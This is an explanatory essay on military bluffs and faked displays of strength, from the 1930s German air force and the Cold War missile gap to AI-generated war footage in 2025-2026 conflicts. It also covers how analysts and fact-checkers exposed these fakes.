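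Employers on Freelancer.com learned much faster than the participants in these experiments. The employers could compare dozens of applications and had money at risk, whereas each participant read one message. Molnar told Dolan that the next studies would test whether high stakes or a bad personal experience triggers suspicion. Hypothetical stakes did not seem to raise suspicion, since readers' implied suspicion was lowest, at 14%, for the data analyst's cover letter, though no one in that experiment was actually hiring.

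A member of the public who sees one clip of a burning base is in roughly the same position as Zhu and Molnar's readers, while an analyst who collects all of a rival's footage is closer to the employer.

Zhu and Molnar offer another explanation that applies to both. Wrongly accusing an honest friend may do more social harm than believing a dishonest one, so people prefer to trust when they are unsure. Between hostile states the balance may be reversed. Doubting an enemy's video does little social harm, but a government that wrongly dismisses a real weapon can lose a war.

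### Does suspicion spread to true evidence?

In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, readers who learned that a message could be either human-written or AI-generated rated Alex 0.26 lower than readers who knew that Alex had written it. An honest sender whose audience has just heard a warning about AI would be rated lower in the same way, even without having used AI.

The liar's dividend is the deliberate use of doubt about what is true. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real scandals involving politicians, and some also saw an invented response in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. Some of these responses stressed how hard it had become to know what was true, while others blamed political opponents to rally the politician's supporters.

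Both kinds of denial increased support for the politician, among members of the opposing party as well as the politician's own. They worked better than apologizing or staying silent, but they worked only against written reports. When participants saw video of the scandal, calling it fake did little or nothing for the politician. The denials did not reduce general trust in the media.

A government that wants to deny a defeat should find it harder to explain away footage of its burning aircraft than a newspaper report of the same loss. This difference may not last. Video presumably resisted denial because people thought it was hard to fake, and the researchers ran their surveys before convincing AI video became easy to make. People had little reason to believe the first "it's a deepfake" defenses, but they now see genuine war footage wrongly called fake, as well as fake footage wrongly called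 genuine.

The experiments also concern politicians whom voters might forgive out of party loyalty. A foreign government that denies a loss can't draw on that loyalty abroad, though it can count on something similar at home. A denial that blames the enemy seems particularly well suited to wartime, when the damaging footage often does come from the enemy.

### What governments have that survey respondents lack

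Experiments on the public are a better guide to how officials reason than critics often assume. Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental results in which researchers had tried the same treatment on political elites and on the public, and found that political scientists had overstated the difference between the two groups. Much of the gap in their attitudes came from differences in ordinary background characteristics, not from elites' special expertise.

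Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) repeated several survey experiments with different amounts of realism and found no evidence that making a scenario hypothetical changed the results substantially. Adding detail, however, weakened the effects. Quek removed names, alliances and history from the story about countries X and Z to isolate the effect of cost. In a real crisis, observers judge a signal alongside everything else they know about the sender, so the differences Quek found are probably larger than those a real threat would produce.

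How quickly people judge may also matter. Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer combined a time-pressure experiment with a survey, an analysis of texts by American officials during the Cold War and a case study of President Reagan. They found that snap judgments favor standing firm and hitting back, while careful thought leans toward diplomacy. Survey respondents can take their time, but a leader's phone may show a video of an attack before any analyst has looked at it.

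The largest difference between governments and the participants in these experiments is the evidence they can consult. A defense ministry can compare a video of a missile launch with its own radar tracks, satellite passes and intercepted messages, and can keep specialists working on it for days. We can infer little about such an organization from an accuracy of 62% on a quiz. That result is more relevant to soldiers, voters, donors and reporters, whose beliefs can still limit what their governments can do. None of the experiments described here gave participants a secret source and then showed them a fake that contradicted it, so they cannot show which one a government would believe.

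## Historical bluffs and what they led rivals to do

Governments judging a rival's real displays of capability can use spies, aircraft and specialists, which survey respondents lack. Declassified files show that governments were still badly wrong for years at a time, mostly because those sources could not yet reach what was on display.

### The German air force, 1935 to 1938

In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force, which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. Later that month the British ministers John Simon and Anthony Eden asked Hitler in Berlin how strong it was. Hitler hesitated, then said Germany had reached parity with Great Britain. Eden remembered the "grim foreboding" this answer caused, in a passage reproduced on the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

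Hitler's claim was false. Another account on Weapons and Warfare puts the German air force that month at about 500 aircraft, of which 200 were operational first-line types. Simon repeated the claim to Parliament on April 3, according to Hansard (1935), its official record. One member complained of a "complete discrepancy" between Hitler's figures and the government's own. The air ministry's spokesman replied that accurate figures were very difficult to get, as Hansard's *Great Britain and Germany Air Strength* records. The Cabinet largely accepted Hitler's claim even though the government's own estimates were lower. Gordon's *Long-Term Deception*, a study of German rearmament, suggests that Hitler might have expected this because British politicians had voiced their fear of German airpower so often that Berlin knew they could be deceived.

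On May 2 the prime minister repeated a pledge that Britain would never accept inferiority in the air to Germany, according to *Air Armaments*, a cable report in the Papers Past archive. Later that month the government announced a plan for about 1,500 first-line aircraft at home by 1937. Britain had begun to expand its air force the year before, so Hitler's claim sped up an existing build-up.

By August 1938 the German air force was strong, and Hitler was threatening Czechoslovakia, an ally of France. That month General Joseph Vuillemin, the head of the French air force, visited Berlin on a long-standing invitation. The visit looked cordial from outside, and The Spectator's *The German Transatlantic Flight* (1938) welcomed both the friendly reception and a German airliner's genuine 25-hour flight from Berlin to New York.

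The tour combined real strength with staged displays. In a widely repeated story, Ernst Udet, who ran aircraft development, was flying Vuillemin in a slow courier plane when a new Heinkel fighter passed them at full speed. In the story, Udet remarked that a second production line was ready and a third would follow within two weeks. The fighter never went into mass production.

Vuillemin reported to Paris that the French air force would barely survive a week of combat with Germany, as Phillips (2018) recounts in *Eighty years ago Berlin shares plummet*. At the end of September, France and Britain signed the Munich agreement, which gave Germany the Czech borderlands without a fight.

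The tour probably did not decide the matter. France had very few modern aircraft in 1938, so Vuillemin had good reason to be gloomy before he left Paris, and the French government also doubted that Britain would fight. But the display hid German weaknesses that might have mattered in the argument. The historian Williamson Murray found that only about 1,700 of Germany's roughly 2,900 combat aircraft were ready to fly that August.

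France also responded by buying aircraft from the United States. On August 28, 1939, days before the war, the French air minister told the American ambassador that Germany and Italy had an estimated 6,500 first-line planes, against 3,000 for France, Britain and Poland. He also said that France would need at least 2,800 planes from abroad in the first six months, as Bullitt reported in *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*. Whether or not the estimate was accurate, the minister was asking for planes and had no reason to lower it.

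### The bomber gap

In the spring of 1954 the Soviet Union showed a single Bison, a new jet bomber that appeared able to reach the United States. A year later American observers watching rehearsals for the May Day parade saw as many as ten in the air at once. *May Day* (1955), a briefing prepared for the National Security Council, called the program "substantially more advanced than we had estimated". Analysts had not expected series production until the third quarter of 1955.

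At an air display that year, the Soviets apparently flew the same ten Bison bombers around the reviewing stand in different formations. According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a later official history, American observers thought they had seen at least 20. Because an air force can never put all its aircraft up at once, they inferred a fleet of as many as 40. The ten were probably every Bison in existence. Accounts of the trick vary, and the arms control blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes ten bombers of two types passing over the stand six times in July.

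The trick required Moscow to burn some fuel and, unusually for a secretive government, to seek publicity. CIA's *Soviet Aviation Show Off Plans* (1955) reported that in June 1955 Soviet engineers at a trade fair in Toronto called an American air display "obsolete" and told people to watch for "something new" in Moscow.

American forecasts rose steeply. In January 1957 the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, a slower turboprop bomber. They expected it to have 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1960, according to CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (1957). In 1960 they estimated that it had about 135 of the two types combined.

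In 1956, without waiting to confirm how many bombers the Soviets had, Congress voted about $900 million more for the Air Force than President Eisenhower had asked for. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviets had almost 100 Bison bombers. That summer the U-2, a new American spy plane that flew above the reach of Soviet fighters, photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases, and the photographs showed no Bisons at any of them. Based on this evidence, the White House refused requests for more B-52 bombers, according to CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*.

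The photographs did not settle the argument because they were secret. When the CIA lowered its production figures in November 1956 without saying why, some members of Congress suspected that the White House had ordered the change to save money. Many CIA analysts lacked clearance to see the photographs, which may be one reason the January 1957 forecast was so high, six months after the flights. Another possible reason is that a picture of an empty base in 1956 could not show what the Soviets would build by 1960. The forecasters assumed that Moscow would need heavy bombers until its missiles were ready, although the Army's intelligence chief thought so large a force unlikely. The Soviets were dissatisfied with the Bison, built fewer than 100, and turned to missiles.

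### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev then went much further, claiming on February 5, 1959, that the country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles" and that this was no mere rhetoric. CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact that June, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history that has since been declassified.

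An expert panel had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet missile tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August it had counted only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviets were proceeding deliberately and had no crash program. But testing continued, so analysts assumed that Moscow would deploy the missile widely once it was ready.

The next joint forecast, the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, predicted 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. Air Force intelligence, which believed Moscow wanted "decisive military superiority", expected 640 by mid-1963 and 880 a year later. The table compares this forecast and two from 1961 with what American analysts later established.

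| Date of forecast | Launchers in mid-1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 | Air Force figure for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | 350 to 450 | 640 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | 150 to 300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | 75 to 125 | About 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 | 91 |

The first Soviet ICBM used supercooled fuel that could not stay in the missile for long, and it needed enormous support facilities. Analysts later inferred that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor.

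American photographs could have exposed the Soviet missile bluff sooner if the U-2 had kept flying over Soviet territory. On May 1, 1960, the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two suspected launch complexes, and the overflights ended. That August, U.S. intelligence agencies produced an estimate with 36 dissenting footnotes, in which forecasts of Soviet launchers for mid-1963 ranged from 200 to 700.

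Several sources corrected the error within about a year. An American satellite returned its first usable film in August 1960, and by the following summer satellites had photographed missile complexes under construction. Clandestine sources and a burst of flights to the test range revealed that a new missile had exploded there in October 1960, killing or injuring hundreds of people, which suggested that the Soviets would soon replace the old one. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the CIA and the British, reported in May 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to appear to have a huge missile force when he had practically none.

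In September 1961 US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. Their National Intelligence Estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), said that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". The Soviets did have an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe, but few of the ICBMs that Americans feared.

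Khrushchev's boasts won few concessions. A six-month deadline for the West to accept a German peace treaty on Soviet terms passed without agreement in 1959 because the NATO countries held together. In the United States, the supposed missile gap became an issue in the 1960 presidential election, and in early 1961 the Kennedy administration sped up its own missile programs. The build-up continued after the September estimate. Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, said in 1967 that the United States had ended up with more missiles than it had planned or needed because it had prepared for a Soviet expansion that was possible but did not happen at first. After a senior Pentagon official announced American superiority in October 1961, the Soviet defense minister accused the United States of preparing a surprise attack. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to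 make up for the shortage his boasts had hidden.

The boasts were probably a secondary cause of the American alarm. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a draft talking paper, put the surge in Soviet missile tests and space flights first. Horelick and Rush (1965), in *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy*, gave more weight to the deception, which they saw as an attempt to gain politically from weapons the Soviets did not have. Both views can be right if the tests gave Americans a reason to believe the boasts.

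### Iraq and the difficulty of proving a negative

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs under inspection, and kept economic sanctions in place until it did. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons. Helfont (2023) writes in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* that soon after the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, it became clear that Iraq had none. Iraq had destroyed its remaining stocks in 1991, mostly in secret and without records that could satisfy inspectors.

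Saddam Hussein may have been bluffing Iran, with which Iraq had fought an eight-year war. The CIA-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion concluded in 2004 that he was. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about the American reaction to his refusal to readmit inspectors. If he was bluffing, he acted like the unarmed states in Baliga and Sjöström's model, which are safer when rivals are unsure whether they are armed. But Saddam had a reason to present his catastrophic decision to the interviewer as a strategy.

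*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) offered a different explanation. Iraq had lied to the inspectors in the early 1990s, so each new admission showed that its earlier declarations had been false and made an end to the sanctions less likely, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. In 1995, for example, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq hurriedly handed over many documents, including evidence of a larger biological weapons program than it had admitted, and the inspectors trusted it less afterward.

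Iraqi leaders also had trouble controlling their own officials. Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi records to trace disagreements within the state over what to disclose and deny. Even when a government orders full disclosure, a frightened official may hold back papers or tidy up a site before inspectors arrive, and outsiders will see a cover-up. Saddam also had a personal reason to obstruct inspectors. By the late 1990s their search for hidden weapons had led them to the security units that protected him, and he feared for his life.

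The events of late 2002 fit Braut-Hegghammer's account better than the bluffing account. Saddam let the inspectors return and declared that Iraq had no banned weapons, which a leader determined to keep everyone guessing would not have done. Bluffing may explain his behavior in part of the 1990s, when he had more to gain from doubt and invasion was a remote threat.

Outsiders took Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors as evidence of guilt, reasoning that no innocent country would endure a decade of sanctions when it could end them by cooperating. The strength of this inference depends on how likely an innocent Iraq would have been to obstruct. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Iraq has hidden weapons, and that an armed Iraq would obstruct inspectors 90% of the time. If an unarmed Iraq would obstruct only 10% of the time, obstruction raises the probability of weapons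 to 90%. If an unarmed Iraq had enough other reasons to obstruct that it would do so 80% of the time, obstruction raises the probability only to 53%.

An essay on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that the United States invaded Iraq mainly to stop a suspected nuclear program, which Washington thought would cause a large and rapid shift of power in Iraq's favor. If so, the war fits Robert Powell's model of preventive action, except that the expected shift was imaginary.

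### Edited pictures and mislabeled missiles

Governments retouched or staged military photographs long before they had AI. In 1940 German propagandists repainted about a dozen surplus Heinkel fighters with the markings of different squadrons and photographed them to suggest that a new fighter, the "He 113", was in service. British pilots reported fighting it during the Battle of Britain.

In July 2008 the media arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a photograph of four missiles in flight, and newspapers around the world put it on their front pages. A day later a nearly identical photograph surfaced that showed three missiles in flight and a fourth still on its launcher. Someone had apparently hidden the failed launch with copies of the smoke and dust around the other missiles. The news agency AFP withdrew the edited picture. The edit needed only ordinary software, and it shifted news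 coverage from the real missile test to the faked photograph.

In January 2016 North Korean television showed Kim Jong Un watching a missile rise from the sea into the clouds, apparently launched from a submarine. South Korea's military said the North had spliced in footage of a different missile from 2014. Analysts at the Middlebury Institute examined the video frame by frame and concluded that the missile had exploded soon after its engine lit. North Korea had tested a nuclear bomb two days before the broadcast, and rival governments reacted far more to the bomb than to the video. In August 2016 a missile launched from a North Korean submarine flew about 500 kilometers.

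The North made a similar claim in March 2022, when it said it had launched its largest missile, the Hwasong-17. Five days later South Korea's defense ministry said the missile was probably an older type, the Hwasong-15. Infrared data showed two engine nozzles instead of four, and the shadows in the official film did not match the time of the launch. The ministry thought Kim wanted to reassure people in Pyongyang, where a missile had blown up overhead eight days before the launch. Some independent analysts thought the later missile could have been a Hwasong-17 after all. The label mattered little to the United States, because the missile had climbed more than 6,200 kilometers, high enough to show that it could reach the American mainland on a flatter path. In November the North launched a missile that South Korea accepted as a Hwasong-17.

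In both North Korean cases, the state claimed to have a working weapon several months before it did. An analyst who spotted the fake and concluded that the program was a sham would have made a worse mistake than one who believed the video.

### An American test

Strong states also have reasons to fake a success. In 1983 and 1984 the US Army ran four tests of an interceptor meant to destroy incoming warheads by colliding with them. Only the fourth hit its target. In 1993 four unnamed former officials told The New York Times that the missiles had carried radio beacons to make sure they collided. The Independent quoted one of them as saying, "We rigged the test." According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*, the officials said that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had approved a deception program aimed at Moscow, which Weinberger would neither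 confirm nor deny.

GAO, Congress's auditor, supported only part of the story in *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994). There had been a plan to make near misses look like hits, meant to influence Soviet perceptions and arms control talks. It was in place for the first two tests, did not affect their results, and ended before the third. GAO concluded that in the fourth test the interceptor steered by its own infrared sensor and struck the target. But the Army had made the target easier for the sensor to detect, and the Pentagon had not told Congress about this or the deception plan.

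The Army's plan to fake missile defense test results had no obvious effect on Moscow, which had objected to American missile defense since President Reagan announced a major program in March 1983. The clearest harm was at home, where Congress went on to spend about $30 billion on the program without knowing about the plan. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* found that the program's managers had also inaccurately described some results of four out of seven later flight tests.

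A strong state's exaggeration is harder to catch because much of what it shows is real. The Army did have an interceptor that could hit a warhead in space, but it was unclear how well it would do against a target that nobody had made easier to see.

### How far to trust the record

The political scientist John Mearsheimer concluded in *Why Leaders Lie* (2011) that leaders seldom lie to each other and lie more often to their own people. Governments rarely take a rival's word on matters of survival, so lies between them seldom work. Mearsheimer distinguished lying from concealment and from spin, which is arranging facts in a flattering way, and thought both were much more common than lying. Many capability displays resemble spin. In 1955, for example, the Soviet Union flew real bombers over Moscow and did not have to say how many there were.

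The known cases are also a biased sample of all bluffs. Historians usually learn of a bluff because somebody exposed it, while a successful one may never be distinguished from real strength. Suppose historians learn of half of all failed bluffs but only one in ten successful ones. If they know of eight failures and two successes, the real numbers would be about 16 failures and 20 successes. In that case, 80% of the known bluffs failed even though more than half of all bluffs worked.

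Access to archives skews the sample further. Historians know a good deal about Nazi Germany and Saddam's Iraq because foreign armies captured their files, and about American and British mistakes because those governments eventually publish many of their papers. They know much less about what Chinese or North Korean leaders have believed about their rivals. Historians may also see bluffs where there were none. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Iraq was telling the truth in 2002 and nobody believed it, and the missile gap came at least as much from American assumptions as from Khrushchev.

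It is risky to generalize from the build-ups that followed the German and Soviet bluffs. Britain in 1935 and the United States in 1956 and 1961 were rich enough to arm, and each had other reasons to do so. Poorer rivals may have given way quietly and left no record of debate for historians. Still, in all three cases the bluffer ended up facing a stronger opponent, and none of the build-ups stopped when the truth came out.

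How quickly the truth came out varied widely.

| Display | What corrected it | Time until correction |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian missile photograph, 2008 | A second photograph of the same launch | A day |
| North Korean video, 2016 | Frame-by-frame analysis | Days |
| North Korean missile claim, 2022 | Infrared data, shadows in the film | Five days |
| Soviet flypast, 1955 | Photographs from spy planes | About a year, longer for official forecasts |
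| Khrushchev's missile boast, 1959 | Satellite photographs, test data, a spy | Two and a half years |
| American interceptor tests, 1983 | Leaks to the press, then auditors | About ten years |
| Iraq's supposed weapons | Invasion and a search of the country | About 12 years after Iraq destroyed them |

Corrections came fastest for claims about a single event that someone else had also recorded. They took longer for claims about how many weapons a state had, or whether it had any, because observers had to survey a whole country to check.

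Human sources were valuable, but their reliability varied. Penkovsky was right about Soviet missiles, although analysts did not rely on his word alone. Hussein Kamel correctly told UN inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, but American officials still believed otherwise. They gave far more weight to an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories.

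### Lessons for a threat assessor

A threat assessor can ask what else would exist if a display were real. Roland Inlow, who headed the CIA's Guided Missiles Branch, estimated that building the missile force in the early forecasts would have taken up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. American intelligence had seen no sign of them. Analysts explained the lack of launch sites by saying that spy planes had not covered the whole country, but Parkinson and Potter write that the analysts had no such explanation for the missing workforce.

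Observers learn more from finding nothing when they know how much they have searched. By September 1961 American intelligence had good coverage of more than half of the area where Soviet missile sites were most likely. Analysts expected eight launchers to a complex, so 200 launchers would have meant 25 complexes, and about 12 of them should have shown up. Analysts had found five confirmed or possible ones. If 25 complexes had been scattered at random, the chance of seeing so few would have been about one in 500.

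An assessor should also separate the count of what a rival has from the forecast of what it will build, because one display can distort both. After the 1955 flypast, American analysts overcounted existing Bisons by a few dozen at most, but within two years their forecast was too high by hundreds. The September 1961 forecast did well because analysts based it on identified construction sites and how long each took to complete.

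Readers also need to consider the interests of whoever made an estimate. The US Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, gave the highest figures for Soviet missiles in every disputed estimate from 1960 on. Its officers may have been sincere, and they were right that satellites and spy planes were missing things. But they withheld their list of suspected launch sites from the other agencies until an interagency committee demanded it in writing. When the committee's working group checked about 95 possible locations, it could confirm only the test range.

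When the evidence remains unclear, gathering better intelligence is usually cheaper than building more weapons, and easier to reverse. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, called the 1956 pictures of Soviet bomber bases "million-dollar" photography. Congress had just added about $900 million to the Air Force budget because of Soviet bombers that did not exist.

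## AI-made displays of military strength in the wars of 2025 and 2026

In the historical cases, corrections came fastest when someone else had recorded the event on display. Most AI-made displays in the wars of 2025 and 2026 showed events of that kind, such as a jet shot down, a warship on fire or a flag over a captured town. The government that had supposedly lost the jet, ship or town already knew what had happened. The fakes could still mislead others who didn't, including foreign arms buyers, mediating governments, the public and sometimes the sender's own leaders.

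### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and Pakistan claimed to have shot down five Indian aircraft, including three French-made Rafales. India admitted losses but gave no number. General Jérôme Bellanger, the head of the French air force, had seen evidence of three losses, according to The Independent's *France says China used embassies to undermine sales of French fighter jet*. One was a Rafale, the first known to be lost in combat. Pakistan's supporters therefore had a real success to exaggerate, as the Tehran Times did with its radar.

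Soch Fact Check's *The Daily Telegraph did not publish article praising Pakistan Air Force* found that social media users were sharing an apparent front page of the British newspaper the day after the ceasefire between India and Pakistan. The headline called Pakistan's air force the "undisputed king of the skies". On May 15, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, quoted it to the Senate as proof that praise for the air force also came from outside Pakistan. The Indian government's fact-checkers called the page a fabrication the next day, according to Alt News' *Pak deputy PM leads nation in praising Air Force*.

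*Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online*, by the British charity Full Fact, reports that the Telegraph said its archives held no such headline. It also points to jumbled text and a misspelled web address as signs of AI. The Pakistani outlet Geo also found the article to be fake in *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force*.

Praise from a foreign newspaper is more credible than a government's boast because the newspaper has its own reputation to protect. The forger exploited that reputation. India's fact-checkers accused Pakistan of endorsing the forgery on purpose, but Dar may have believed it was real.

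The campaign against the Rafale had a commercial purpose as well. French officials told The Associated Press that the campaign included doctored pictures of wreckage, AI-generated content and video-game clips presented as combat footage. French researchers found more than 1,000 newly created accounts that promoted Chinese technology as superior. The officials could not link the online posts directly to the Chinese government, but they concluded that defense attachés at Chinese embassies had made the same arguments to Rafale buyers, citing accounts from the countries approached. China's defense ministry called the allegations groundless.

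In November 2025 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an American government body, stated in its *U.S.-China Security and Foreign Affairs (Year in Review)* (2025) that China had started the campaign and used fake accounts to spread AI images of Rafale "debris" to help sell its own J-35 fighter. The commission corrected this the same month in its *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025). In the corrected version, China "actively" participated in the campaign rather than starting it, and used mislabeled photographs and video-game clips rather than AI images, to promote the J-10 rather than the J-35. By then the press had spread the original version. ThePrint, an Indian news site, quoted a passage that credited the claim about AI images to French intelligence.

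AI images of Rafale wreckage may well have circulated, since French officials listed AI content among the material they saw. But the commission no longer claims that China spread them. Its mistake shows that observers can also overestimate how much of a rival's propaganda is made with AI, since an old photograph with a false caption works just as well.

### Israel and Iran, June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, and Iran responded with missiles and drones. Within about a week, the three most-viewed fake videos found by the BBC's verification team had passed 100 million views combined, according to the BBC's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation*. One fake image of dozens of missiles falling on Tel Aviv had 27 million views. View counts don't measure how many people saw the fakes or believed them. Emmanuelle Saliba of the analyst group Get Real told the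 BBC that this was the first time anyone had used generative AI at scale during a conflict.

Many posts claimed that Iran had shot down Israel's American-made F-35 stealth fighters. Lisa Kaplan, who runs the analyst group Alethea, estimated that if all the clips were real, Iran would have destroyed 15% of Israel's F-35 fleet. The BBC had not authenticated any of them. In one AI image of a jet lying in the desert, the bystanders were as big as the nearby vehicles and the sand showed no sign of an impact. Another clip, with 21.1 million views on TikTok, came from a flight simulator.

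Iranian state media shared fake footage of strikes and an AI image of a downed F-35, while the Israeli military posted old footage of missile barrages as if it were new. Pro-Israeli accounts mostly tried to make the Iranian government look weak at home. One widely shared AI video showed Iranians in the streets of Tehran chanting their love for Israel.

Kaplan attributed part of the interest in F-35s to a network of accounts that Alethea had earlier linked to Russian influence operations. Kaplan thinks Russia cannot counter the F-35, so it tries to reduce support for the plane in countries that might use it. Russia could benefit from a bluff about Iran's air defenses even if Iran did not, much as Chinese aircraft makers could benefit from Pakistan's claims about the Rafale.

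### The United States, Israel and Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. By March 4, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify thought the war might already hold the record for viral AI-made videos and images in a conflict, according to the European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines*.

The Tehran Times radar image came from this war. The newspaper published a fake image of a base in Bahrain and said the base was in Qatar. DW found that Iran had actually attacked the Bahrain base and that genuine satellite pictures showed damage there.

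A video of the American aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln burning at sea was on X by March 1. Ward (2026) reported in *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran war* that President Trump later described calling American generals to find out whether it was real. Trump then wrote on Truth Social, his social network, "Not only was it not burning, it was not even shot at", and added that Iran knew better than to try.

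Fact-checkers without military contacts compared the video with real photographs of the carrier. *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that the lines on the flight deck did not match. The article also suggests asking whether an event with many witnesses appears in only one video. If a carrier were sinking, other people nearby would probably have filmed it.

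Marc Owen Jones, who studies disinformation at Northwestern University in Qatar, suggested to Ward that one purpose of exaggerating Iran's successes could be to get Gulf states that felt exposed to press the United States to calm the conflict. If so, the intended audience was governments that could not immediately check what had happened to an American ship or a neighbor's base. These posts circulated alongside reports of real damage. Iranian strikes did hit a terminal at Dubai's airport, for example, but a video of a rocket hitting the Burj Khalifa, the city's tallest tower, was AI-made.

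### Russian flags over Ukrainian towns

In Ukraine, the fakes were mostly about territory. Analysts who map the front line rely on geolocation, matching the roads, roofs and trees in a video with satellite pictures to work out where it was filmed. Since at least September 2025, Russian soldiers had exploited this method by slipping into a town they did not hold and raising a flag for the camera, according to *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group that publishes daily maps of the front.

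A real video of a Russian soldier with a flag in a Ukrainian town was poor evidence that Russia controlled the town, but it did show that a soldier had reached it, often at great risk. Ukraine's National Guard reported that soldiers came in pairs and filmed themselves, and that Ukrainian troops then killed them. With AI, a unit could make the video without sending anyone. From June 2026, Russian sources used AI to insert soldiers with flags into real footage of Ukrainian towns.

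ISW counted at least 35 suspected cases between June 1 and August 30, including 13 in July and 14 in August. Commercial detection software flagged at least 10 of them as AI-altered with high confidence. The 35 are not proven fakes, but ISW thinks the true total is higher because the software sometimes misses alterations that a trained viewer can plainly see. The software's results suggested that the makers had used two publicly available tools, Sora from the American company OpenAI and Seedance from the Chinese company ByteDance.

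These videos are a small part of a larger output. The company Sensity AI identified more than 1,000 synthetic videos aimed at soldiers, civilians and Western audiences, according to Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, cited in Kyiv Post's *Russia Turns AI Videos Into Mass Disinformation Weapon, Ukraine Says*.

ISW judged the flag videos to be a grassroots effort by several military bloggers and some units, not a program run from Moscow. The videos featured at least 10 regiments and brigades. One blogger credited the 36th Motorized Rifle Brigade with seizing seven settlements more than 10 kilometers ahead of the actual Russian line. ISW thinks units wanted to show superiors that they had met their deadlines, or to make exaggerated claims more convincing to the public. Kyiv Post's *Russia Floods Info Space With AI War Videos as Gains Stall* reports that ISW linked the trend to slowing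 real advances.

Russia's Defense Ministry still reposted several of the clips, according to a Financial Times investigation summarized in NV's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026). One showed a soldier waving a flag from a ruined building in Dobropillya, which commanders had told President Putin in October they had captured. Nearly three weeks after Putin announced its fall, Ukrainian troops still held their lines in the city.

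Russian sources also used such footage to deny territorial losses. On August 12 President Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had retaken 26 settlements in the Oleksandrivka area, and ISW estimated that Ukraine had regained about 627 square kilometers there and in a neighboring sector since January. Two days later a Russian source posted videos of soldiers supposedly still holding several of these settlements. Detection software flagged six of the scenes as altered by AI, with high confidence.

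*Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) reports that in November a military blogger posted a clip of a supposed Russian artillery strike in the city of Druzhkivka, and that ISW cited the clip as AI-doctored.

### How investigators exposed the fakes

Provenance marks, which record how a file was made, gave the clearest evidence that an image was AI-made. Google adds an invisible watermark called SynthID to images from its AI tools, and its own detector can find it. Chopra reported that the news agency AFP found the watermark in a fake satellite image that purported to show that American and Israeli jets had been fooled into bombing a painted outline of an aircraft while Iran moved its real planes elsewhere. SynthID also showed that Google's AI had made a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag, which Iran's embassy in Austria posted after an attack on a school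 in the Iranian town of Minab killed at least 168 people.

Some makers left the logo of Gemini, Google's AI model, visible in the corner of AI-made images showing American soldiers in Iranian captivity and a satellite view of burning oil fields in Qatar.

Finding a mark shows that an image is AI-made, but not finding one proves little, because many generators add no mark that Google's detector can read. Suppose half of a batch of suspicious images are fake, and the detector finds a mark in three out of ten fakes. An image with no detected mark still has about a 41% chance of being fake (0.35/0.85). A government that planned a deception carefully would presumably use a tool that leaves no mark.

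Geolocation exposed the Tehran Times image because the newspaper named the wrong country. It does not expose the Russian flag videos, because the towns in them are real and correctly identified. Some bloggers supplied maps to help viewers confirm the place. Geolocation, which is designed to catch mislabeled footage, can therefore make a fake look more trustworthy. ISW advises examining the soldiers and flags instead.

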